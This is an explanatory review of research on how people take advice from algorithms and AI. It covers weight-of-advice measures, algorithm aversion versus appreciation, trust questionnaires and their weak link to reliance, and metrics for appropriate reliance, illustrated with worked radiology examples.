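weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

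*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used this photograph task and two others. Everyone in the photograph task saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the actual weight. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates, and told others that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

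| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "people" label |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph (202 participants) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next chart position of ten songs (215 participants) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (286 participants) | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In all three tasks, people moved further toward the same number when they believed it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the matchmaking task. On average, the researchers predicted instead that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports that most studies using this judge-advisor procedure find either appreciation or no difference.

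Appreciation does not mean that people rely on the algorithm enough. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

*V*(self) / (*V*(self) + *V*(advice)),

where *V* is the variance of each estimate's error. Advice from one equally good person therefore deserves a weight of 0.5. The average of 314 such people has an error variance 314 times smaller, so it deserves a weight of 314/315, or practically 1.

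Logg and colleagues tested people against these two benchmarks in an experiment with 671 participants. They gave advice from one randomly chosen person an average weight of 0.24, compared with a benchmark of 0.50. They gave advice from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people an average weight of 0.34, compared with a benchmark of 1.00. The participants showed algorithm appreciation, but they under-relied on the algorithm by more (0.66) than on the person (0.26).

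### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because experiments use different procedures. Someone who gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45 and her own 0.55 counts as appreciative if she would have given another person's estimate only 0.30. If she had to bet on one estimate alone, she might well choose her own, and a researcher using that procedure would count her as averse, even if her view of the algorithm had not changed.

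Results also depend on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline bet without giving anyone information about past performance. They found that 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% bet on it over their own. Participants rated the algorithm about equally in both groups, and they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. Overconfidence in one's own judgment can therefore be mistaken for distrust of algorithms.

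People are less likely to favor an algorithm when the alternative is an expert rather than a stranger. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. This need not be an error, because nobody knows how much weight a single doctor deserves compared with an unspecified computer. In Logg's own experiments, the human advice came mostly from groups of ordinary participants or from one anonymous participant. A person who gives an algorithm more weight than one stranger may expect it to be more accurate. The three tasks in the table avoid most of this problem because the "people" label also referred to a large group.

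Experts also respond differently to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public on the photograph task and three forecasts, about car sales, a response to a cyber attack and Brexit. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so they seemed reluctant to take advice in general. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the public's with human advice but less accurate with algorithmic advice, because the public made more use of advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

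Much of the apparent disagreement between the Dietvorst and Logg teams comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants received no information about its accuracy. In the comparable control groups in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, people either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Other researchers have since cited those experiments as proof that people generally reject algorithms, but the experiments did not show that.

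But seeing errors does not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra in which people favoured an argument on a logic problem when it came from an "expert system", and still did after seeing the system make mistakes. Ten or fifteen practice rounds are also too few to show much about what people do after hundreds.

The kind of task affects how much people rely on algorithms, but people don't reject them in all matters of taste. In studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied on friends more than on software for recommendations of books, films and jokes. In the matchmaking task, which also concerned taste, they gave more weight to the algorithm than to the average opinion of 48 strangers. A friend knows something about the person asking, whereas the strangers knew no more about the couple than an algorithm would.

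### Two attempts to reconcile the evidence

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and they think the task does not need personalization, meaning attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition fails, they prefer humans.

The meta-analysis combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It expresses each result as *d*, the difference in standard deviations between responses to AI and responses to humans, where positive values mean a preference for AI. The average was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when both conditions held and −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) otherwise. The average aversion in the second group was thus about twice as strong as the average appreciation in the first.

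Its supplement gives separate averages for all four combinations, here without eight outlying results:

| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The averages support the account fairly well. The researchers also tried replacing one or both of the original dimensions with how analytical or emotional a task was, but none of these alternatives predicted when people would prefer AI. Individual studies vary widely, though. Even in the favourable cell, about four in five new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could still find mild aversion.

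The account also fits the betting experiments. Ranking states by airline passengers requires no personalization, so people should prefer the model as long as it seems capable, and seeing it make errors makes it seem less capable. The matchmaking result is harder to explain this way, unless people think 48 strangers are no better than an algorithm at judging what suits one person.

Participants who rated an AI's advice, fairness or trustworthiness tended to favour AI more than participants who had to choose an AI or follow its advice. Researchers who rely on ratings may therefore overestimate how readily people will use the same system. However, this comparison is between different studies, and those that recorded behaviour may also differ in other ways, such as the tasks they used.

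The meta-analysis covers articles up to 2022, so it includes the Dietvorst and Logg experiments but hardly anything on the conversational assistants that people have since become used to. Wide experience with these assistants could change how capable people think AI is and how well they think it can personalize, without making the account wrong.

*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarizes a different meta-analysis that makes a related distinction, separating studies by the role participants play. A *bystander* evaluates what an AI or a person has produced, while a *decision-maker* has to accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt the human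 ones. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

In both meta-analyses, people are more favourable to AI when they only have to judge it. The results differ on whether people ever prefer AI on average. In the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis, they do when they see AI as more capable and the task as impersonal. In the marketing meta-analysis, decision-makers favour humans and bystanders favour neither. Greater psychological distance weakens the preference for humans but, judging by the summary, does not reverse it.

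The marketing account does not easily explain Logg's experiments, in which participants revised their own estimates, often with a prize for accuracy, and still relied more on the algorithm. One possible explanation is that guessing a stranger's weight has little personal relevance. Another is the mix of studies, since a meta-analysis with many health and consumer decisions will find more aversion among decision-makers than one with many forecasting tasks. Testing the two accounts against each other would require separately varying the participant's role, the AI's apparent capability and the need for personalization.

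### Which error did the cadets make more often?

The aircraft experiment at West Point seems to provide new evidence of aversion among people who had to act. Kahn and colleagues compared the two kinds of error within each group and concluded that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected right advice 229 times and accepted wrong advice 20 times. For the public, the counts were 718 and 143.

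People did not have equal opportunities to make the two errors, because wrong advice can mislead only those who began with the right answer, and right advice can help only those who began with the wrong one. The count of 229 rejections probably includes people who already agreed with the AI, so most of the 229 may not be rejections.

The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, which allows a rough correction. If they were equally accurate before seeing any advice in the 516 trials, and the AI was right in half of those trials, then about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections came from cadets who had nothing to change. That leaves about 30 real rejections in 59 opportunities, compared with 20 acceptances of wrong advice in 199 opportunities. The ratio of the counts falls from 11:1 to 3:2, but rejection is still more common per opportunity, at roughly a half compared with a tenth.

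Members of the public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, and for them the same correction leaves about 300 rejections in 380 opportunities and 143 acceptances in 410. All these estimates are imprecise because only the main trials had a time limit. The conclusion about which error was more common per opportunity would still hold unless people did much better in the main trials than in practice.

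But this finding is weak evidence about how people respond to algorithms, because people who simply stick to their first answers would produce the same pattern. Neither group switched at a significantly different rate for the AI than for the human analyst. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%).

The AI was also right only half the time, no better than guessing whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Cadets who could identify 77% of aircraft alone would have lost nothing by ignoring it. They could not have known this, because the descriptions mentioned only how much testing and training the AI had received. But rejecting the AI counts as algorithm aversion only if it was at least as good as the cadets' own judgment, and for most of them it probably was not.

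### Getting people to use the algorithm

Researchers have tested many remedies for aversion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020) covers 61 articles and groups the proposed causes and solutions under five themes, including expectations, autonomy and incentives. The follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues tested a remedy based on autonomy by letting people adjust a model's forecasts. In the last experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

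Participants in the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues thought that the model weighed information more consistently than people did, but that people were better at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested the belief about learning in seven preregistered studies and found that it helps explain why people avoid algorithms that have made errors. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them less averse to it, but this remedy is useful only if the algorithm does learn. The models in the betting experiments were fixed formulas that did not improve between forecasts.

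Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on interventions to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion modestly, with an effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues single out two of these changes as promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

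Neither helps a person tell right advice from wrong, and nor does a general warning to be sceptical. A radiologist who learns that 90% of her colleagues find a program useful will probably follow it more often, including when it is wrong, so lower measured aversion does not show that her decisions have improved.

### When moving toward the advice is a mistake

Weight of advice has the same limitation, because its formula measures how far people moved toward the advice and doesn't include the correct answer. In the photograph task, greater weight improved accuracy because the researchers had chosen advice that was almost exactly right. If the advice had been 190 pounds, the same weight of 0.45 would have made many good guesses less accurate, yet it would still have counted as the same level of appreciation.

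Two of the forecasts that Logg and colleagues used show this with real events. One was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and the advice gave this a 20% chance. The other was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and the advice gave this a 12% chance. If a person first says 40% for both and then moves halfway toward the advice, to 30% and 26%, her weight of advice is 0.5 each time.

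The researchers scored forecasts with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no event, this is twice the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Tesla fell short of 80,000, so her score on that forecast improved from 0.32 to 0.18. The sanctions came on 29 December, so her score on that one worsened from 0.72 to 1.10.

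Even the second move may have been sensible. An event with a 12% chance still happens about one time in eight, and this one happened with two days to spare. Whether the advice deserved her trust depends on how its source performs over many forecasts and on what she knew about the source when she moved, so neither a single outcome nor the size of her move can settle it.

The formula also works poorly when the first guess is close to the advice. If a person first guesses 162 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 165, her weight of advice is 3 because she moved three times the distance to the advice. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of recording values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0, so a person who deliberately moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

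Averages also hide differences between people. In the photograph task, the average weight under the "algorithm" label was 0.45, but the standard deviation was 0.37, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. An average like this can come from a group where nearly everyone compromises, or from one where many people ignore the advice and many others adopt it outright. When the algorithm is badly wrong, people who adopt its advice outright repeat the full error, while people who compromise repeat only part of it.

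## Trust questionnaires and how well they predict behaviour

Bets and weights of advice record what people do with an aid, but not what they think of it. Researchers who study trust ask people directly, usually with a questionnaire. Questionnaires are cheap and work with almost any aid. Many researchers also take the answers as a sign of how people will behave, though the evidence for this is weak.

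### Twelve statements about a machine

Researchers measure trust in dozens of ways, including questionnaires, heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. Patton (2023) writes in a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, that the most cited measure is a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They built it from people's judgments of how closely various words relate to trust and distrust.

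A person rates twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8 and then average all twelve.

Suppose a radiologist gives her program a 2 on every distrust statement and a 5 on every other statement. Her reversed distrust ratings are all 6, so her score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or 5.4. A colleague gives every distrust statement a 1, but he doubts the program's accuracy and gives mostly 4s on the other seven statements, for a total of 30. His score is (5 × 7 + 30) / 12, which is also 5.4. His certainty that the program is not deceptive offsets his doubts about its accuracy in the average.

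The score also can't show whether either of them trusts the program too much. Lee and See define calibration as a match between trust and capability, but nobody can say what score would match a program that is right on 90% of scans. A researcher can check only whether people give higher scores to better aids. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on calibration in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They excluded studies that gave no information about the aid's ability, because without it nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate. They concluded that even in the studies they kept, the way researchers measured calibration often limits how the results can be interpreted.

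Asking for a number avoids this problem. Skitka asked her students what share of events their aid announced, and could compare their answers with the true figure. Strictly speaking, such an estimate is a belief about the aid rather than trust, which is the attitude people form from their beliefs.

### Which trust, and when

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into three kinds. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system or task. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as the risks of the task or the person's mood and self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from experience with a particular system.

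A radiologist who answers a questionnaire on the day her hospital installs a program has no experience with it, so her score mostly reflects her disposition and the situation. The same score a year later could reflect her experience of using it on thousands of scans. A researcher who measures her trust only once can't tell whether it is rising or falling, which is one reason some researchers have measured trust over several weeks. Patton found that few experimental papers specify which kind of trust they measured.

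Questionnaires can still reveal things that behaviour does not. Suppose two radiologists each follow the program on 95 of 100 scans. One expects it to be right, while the other thinks it is mediocre but follows it because forty patients are waiting. If the department gives them both more time, the second is more likely to start overruling the program, and only their answers to a questionnaire could have revealed this difference in advance. Researchers can also question people who have never used the program and so have no behaviour to record.

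Questionnaires are more useful for finding out what people expect of an aid than how it affects their work, because people know their expectations better than they know the effects. Experienced programmers, for example, have misjudged even whether an AI tool made them faster or slower.

### The correlation across people

Many researchers treat trust and reliance as nearly the same thing. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 538 articles that measured something described as trust. They included measures of beliefs and intentions as well as behaviour, such as taking an AI's advice. Patton lists several experiments that used behaviour to measure trust, which works only if trust and that behaviour nearly always occur together.

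People who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more, according to a review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence* ("dependence" here means reliance). The average correlation between trust and reliance across people was low.

Patton's dissertation contains an earlier version of the review and gives detailed figures. She lists 25 correlations, from ten papers, between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and their reliance on an aid. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, and she reports an average of 0.15. (She describes this as a weighted average, but it matches the simple average of the correlations she lists. Weighting them by sample size gives about 0.16, which changes nothing important.)

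A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more trusting person will also rely more on the aid in about 55% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

Grouping Patton's correlations by the behaviour recorded gives these simple averages:

| Behaviour | Number of correlations | Average correlation with trust | Range |
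|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the aid's alerts | 10 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Agreeing when the aid gives no alert | 9 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Using the aid, for example by switching it on | 6 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.71 |

The differences between the rows deserve little weight. The 0.71, for instance, comes from only six people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. Also, five of the ten correlations in the first row come from one paper.

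The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than 0.15, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*C*(trust) × *C*(behaviour)),

where *C* is how consistently a measure ranks the same people when researchers repeat it, from 0 to 1. A good questionnaire might reach 0.9. A count of how often a person followed the aid's few errors might reach only 0.4, because chance has a large effect on such a small count. With those values, an observed 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25, and trust would account for about 6% of the differences in reliance. That is still far too little for one to stand in for the other.

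Trust may be more closely related to checking. Patton reports that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less (average correlation −0.31). This would matter for complacency, but the average rests on three correlations from two studies, one of 35 people and the other of six. She left out one study because it measured clicking, which she argued takes more effort than glancing. In that study, more trusting people more often opened additional information before deciding, and including it weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

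Some newer evidence suggests a stronger connection between trust and errors. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School paper on people who adopt an AI's answers without thinking critically about them. People with high trust in AI were especially vulnerable to this when the AI was wrong. This finding is compatible with Patton's low average correlation of 0.15, because the individual correlations vary widely and nearly all come from older kinds of automation. But it is a reason not to assume that the average holds for chatbots.

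### Trust rises faster than reliance

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments in which researchers varied the aid's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. The exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with a share of decisions. Even so, a designer who improves an aid and then measures only trust is likely to overestimate how much people's behaviour has changed.

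Trust and reliance both rise with the quality of the aid but hardly correlate across people. An invented example shows how this can happen. One group of radiologists uses a program that is right on 70% of scans, and another uses one that is right on 90%. The first group rates its trust in the program at 50 out of 100 on average and follows it on 70% of scans. The second group rates its trust at 70 on average and follows its program on 80%. Within each group, however, the more trusting radiologists follow the program no more often than the others.

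Trust and reliance are uncorrelated within each group, but the group with higher average trust also shows more reliance. Trust ratings can therefore help a hospital predict which of two programs its staff will follow more, even if they barely help predict which radiologists will follow a program too readily.

Several studies that Patton cites find that trust *mediates* the effect of an aid's reliability on reliance. A more reliable aid raises trust, and people who trust the aid more also rely on it more. But when experimenters vary the aid's reliability, they change people's beliefs about its accuracy as well as their trust. Those beliefs could cause the increase in reliance, with trust merely rising alongside them.

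### Preferring a human and following the AI

Attitudes and behaviour can also differ when people compare two advisers. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a project with Andreas Kappes, describes two experiments with 138 and 578 participants. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one). They then played an investment game with money at stake, which lasted 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round they chose an amount to invest, saw advice and made a final choice. Some participants received advice from an AI and others from a human.

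In the first experiment, participants slightly preferred human advisers, with an average of 56.8. But the AI's advice shifted their judgements about as much as the human's did, with an average weight of advice of 0.43. The second experiment replicated these results.

A conference abstract on the same 716 people, also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024), concludes that preference and the use of advice are "independent of each other". That is too strong, because people with strong preferences did use advice from their preferred source more. An average of 56.8 is also close to indifference, so most participants may not have cared enough about the source for their preference to show in their investments.

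A newer study from City St George's, University of London, had a similar result. It found that disliking AI does not reduce its effect on people's decisions, according to *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* ("AI sceptics not protected from its influence"), a November 2026 article by the news agency pressetext. This would mean that scepticism doesn't protect people from wrong advice, but also that a bank's good AI adviser can still influence reluctant customers. Weight of advice alone can't show whether Musso's participants were following good or bad advice.

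In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, which should have given participants a reason to distrust it.

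Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did. The chatbot may have made better arguments, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that people respond more to advice because it comes from an AI.

### Why attitudes and behaviour come apart

A person deciding whether to follow an aid compares her trust in it with her confidence in her own judgment. Suppose a senior radiologist rates her trust in a program at 70 and her confidence in herself at 85, while a trainee gives 50 and 35. The trainee trusts the program less but has more reason to follow it. Among such people, trust alone could correlate negatively with reliance.

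Patton compared trust in automation with self-confidence in three experiments where people could choose whether to use the automation. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The second experiment found the same relationship when participants had to detect hostile ships. But they rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done. In the third, which also involved ships, use of the automation was related to changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence and to how demanding participants found the task.

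When people have more work to do, they may check automation less even if their trust in it stays the same or falls. Patton describes two such experiments. In one, by Zhang and Yang, people looked less at the automated task as their workload increased, although their trust did not change. In the other, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at it less and also trusted it less. If trust determined checking, they should have looked more, but they may have been too busy.

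People may also have no real alternative. Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping. A clerk whose employer requires a program may use it all day while distrusting it. The participants in Musso's experiments had more freedom, since they could ignore the advice, but they could not swap an AI adviser for a human one, so some may have used the AI's advice even if they would have preferred a human's.

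The wording of a questionnaire can weaken the relationship further. "The system has integrity" is an odd statement to rate for a program that marks X-rays, and different people may take it to be about the software, the vendor or the hospital. The statements also cover the system as a whole. Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for how far a person's trust distinguishes between an aid's functions. A radiologist may trust a program to find one kind of abnormality and not another, but she can give only one rating for "the system". How much she relies on the program for a particular scan will depend on what that scan shows.

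Finally, an experiment may leave little variation for trust to explain. Participants usually all get the same aid with the same failures, so their trust scores differ mostly because of disposition, their experiences in the session and how they use a seven-point scale. Their behaviour may hardly differ at all. If a program is right on 95% of scans and usually agrees with what the radiologists would have said, nearly all of them will follow it on about 95% of scans, and almost any questionnaire would correlate poorly with how often they follow it. To find out whether trust matters, a researcher needs aids of different quality and enough cases where the person and the aid disagree.

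### Asking people what they intend to do

Some researchers ask about intentions, which come closer to behaviour than trust does. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to get information about a factory from either a conventional dashboard of charts or a chat interface based on a language model. Each person completed three tasks of increasing complexity.

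The researchers measured *intended reliance*, which is how willing people said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. They could not measure the share of recommendations that people accepted, because a dashboard presents data and makes no recommendations. They based their choice of measure on Lee and See's account, which places intention between trust and behaviour.

People reported a lower workload with the chat interface and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently made people more accurate. People did not prefer the chat interface as the sole basis for later decisions.

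Figliè and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intended reliance in place of actual reliance, and describe it as an evaluation that precedes actual reliance. This was a reasonable way to compare two such different tools, but it doesn't show how much people would rely on them in practice. People who would not want to depend on a chat interface alone may still do so on a busy day, when opening the dashboard takes another ten minutes. Intended reliance is also measured without specific advice that could be right or wrong. If a manager says she is very willing to rely on a system, her answer doesn't show whether she plans to over-rely on it or use it well.

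There is some evidence that asking about intentions works better. In Musso's second experiment, people's stated intention to take the advice predicted how far they moved toward it better than their preference between advisers did. This makes sense, because the intention was about the same behaviour that the researchers then measured. But the participants acted on it within the same experiment, which is much easier to predict than what a factory manager will do next month.

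### What trust may still decide

Most of these results concern people who had already been given the aid. Defenders of trust research can reply that trust matters earlier, when people decide whether to adopt an aid, and later, when they decide whether to keep it. A radiologist who distrusts a program may never open it, and so never see its advice. An experiment that shows everyone the advice removes the decision that her trust would have affected most.

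Lee and See's theory supports this defence. They argue that trust guides reliance when an aid is too complex for people to understand fully, and that it replaces supervision when direct observation is impractical. Someone who can check each answer in ten seconds has little need for trust, but a manager deciding whether a department should buy a program can't check its future answers and has to form a general expectation of it.

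The correlations in Patton's review give this defence little support so far. If trust mainly governs whether people use an aid, it should correlate more strongly with use than with agreement, yet the six correlations for use average only 0.07. They come from three studies with samples of 6, 18 and 23 people, which are too small to rule out a substantial effect. Her own experiments are more favourable, since trust did help explain use once she took self-confidence into account.

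Switching automation on and off during an experiment also differs greatly from adopting it at work. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on trust calibration and found only laboratory and online studies, none in the field. A laboratory participant who distrusts an aid can put up with it until the session ends, but an employee can stop using it, go back to the old method or persuade her manager to cancel the contract. Researchers would have to follow her for months to see whether her first questionnaire answers predicted any of this.

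## Scoring reliance against the quality of decisions

A hospital that buys a program for its radiologists wants them to read scans more accurately. Measuring how much they trust the program or how often they follow it doesn't show whether their accuracy has improved. To find out, a researcher has to compare their decisions with the right answers.

### One hundred scans

Suppose a radiologist gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 scans, first alone and then again after seeing a program's answer. Alone, she is right on 70, and the program is right on 80. They agree on 60 scans, 55 correctly and 5 incorrectly. They disagree on the other 40, where the program is right on 25 and the radiologist on 15.

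If she keeps her answer whenever the program agrees with her, her final score depends only on what she does with the 40 disagreements.

| What she does | Switches to the program's answer | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the program | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 40 | 80 |
| Switches on exactly the 25 scans where it is right | 25 | 95 |
| Switches on 25 disagreements at random | 25 | about 76 |

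Researchers describe such behaviour with four common rates:

- The *agreement rate* is the share of all final answers that match the aid's.
- The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer.
- The *over-reliance rate* is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final answer follows it.
- The *under-reliance rate* is the share of cases with right advice in which the final answer goes against it.

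Switching on the right 25 scans gives the same agreement rate (85%) and switch rate (62.5%) as switching on 25 at random, although she gets 19 more scans right. The other two rates do differ. The over-reliance rate is 72% with random switching and 25% with perfect switching, and the under-reliance rate is 12% with random switching and 0% with perfect switching. Even the 25% is misleading, though, because it comes from the five scans that she and the program both got wrong, where she would have made the same mistake without the program.

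Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as the share of all disagreements between person and aid in which the person changes a right answer to the aid's wrong one. By that definition, random switching produces an over-reliance rate of 23% instead of 72%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two papers therefore has to check which denominator each paper used.

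Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Reporting only over-reliance favours people who ignore the aid, because they never follow its wrong advice.

### Right switches and right refusals

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that use only cases where the person and the AI disagree, because agreement doesn't show whose judgment the person relied on.

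*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = right switches / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = right refusals / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Each measure divides by the number of opportunities, which is the correction that the counts from the West Point aircraft experiment needed. The radiologist's final score follows directly from the two measures:

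right answers = 55 + 25 × RAIR + 15 × RSR.

If she switches at random on 62.5% of disagreements, her RAIR is 0.625 and her RSR is 0.375. The two add up to 1 for anyone who switches at random, however often they do it. A sum above 1 means that she switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review without help, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was right on only half of them.

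| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| AI's answer with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

Without highlighting, people switched in 29.6% of their opportunities when the AI was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers in both cases, which suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that they could.

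With highlighting, people followed right advice about eight points more often than wrong advice, which suggests they had some ability to tell the two apart. The researchers argued that highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because RAIR rose while RSR did not fall significantly. But each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment was too small to rule out that RSR fell by as much as RAIR rose.

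Reporting both measures matters because a change in the aid can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed out features of the case, but lower RSR than no explanation.

Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce over-reliance and may also make people stick to their first answer, which could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. If a program marks a scan before the radiologist opens it, she never gives an unaided answer, so her hospital can't calculate either measure from its ordinary records.

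### When more following looks like better judgment

Accuracy alone can also mislead, because it can rise without the radiologist getting any better at recognising the program's errors. If she switches to the program's answer at random, her expected score is 70 plus 10 times the share of disagreements on which she switches. Persuading her to switch on all of them instead of 62.5% therefore raises her score from about 76 to 80.

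*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports two comparisons in which plain-language explanations raised the share of appropriate responses to an AI's advice by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But the explanations' effect on people's tendency to follow the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

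Schoeffer and colleagues show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy through opposite changes in reliance. Suppose one training course teaches the radiologist to always follow the program, which gives her 80 right answers. Another teaches her to switch to the program's answer on only 20 disagreements, 15 where the program is right and 5 where it is wrong, which also gives her 80. Compared with when she switched at random on 25, she follows the program more after the first course and less after the second. Only the second course improves her judgment, and only after that course would she still catch some of the program's errors.

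### A fair standard for a person who can't know the answer

To score 95, the radiologist would have to know which of the 40 disagreements the program got right, and there may be nothing on the screen that reveals this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a fairer standard. They compare people with an imagined rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how often the person and the program are each right on cases of that kind, and uses this to choose between the answers.

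Suppose that the only useful clue is whether a scan is sharp or blurred.

| Disagreements | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sharp scans | 17 | 3 |
| 20 blurred scans | 8 | 12 |

A rational decision-maker follows the program on sharp scans and the radiologist's own answer on blurred ones. This gives 29 right answers among the disagreements and 84 overall, but it also means following wrong advice 3 times and rejecting right advice 8 times. Counted after the fact, these are 11 errors of reliance, even though nobody with the same information could have expected to do better.

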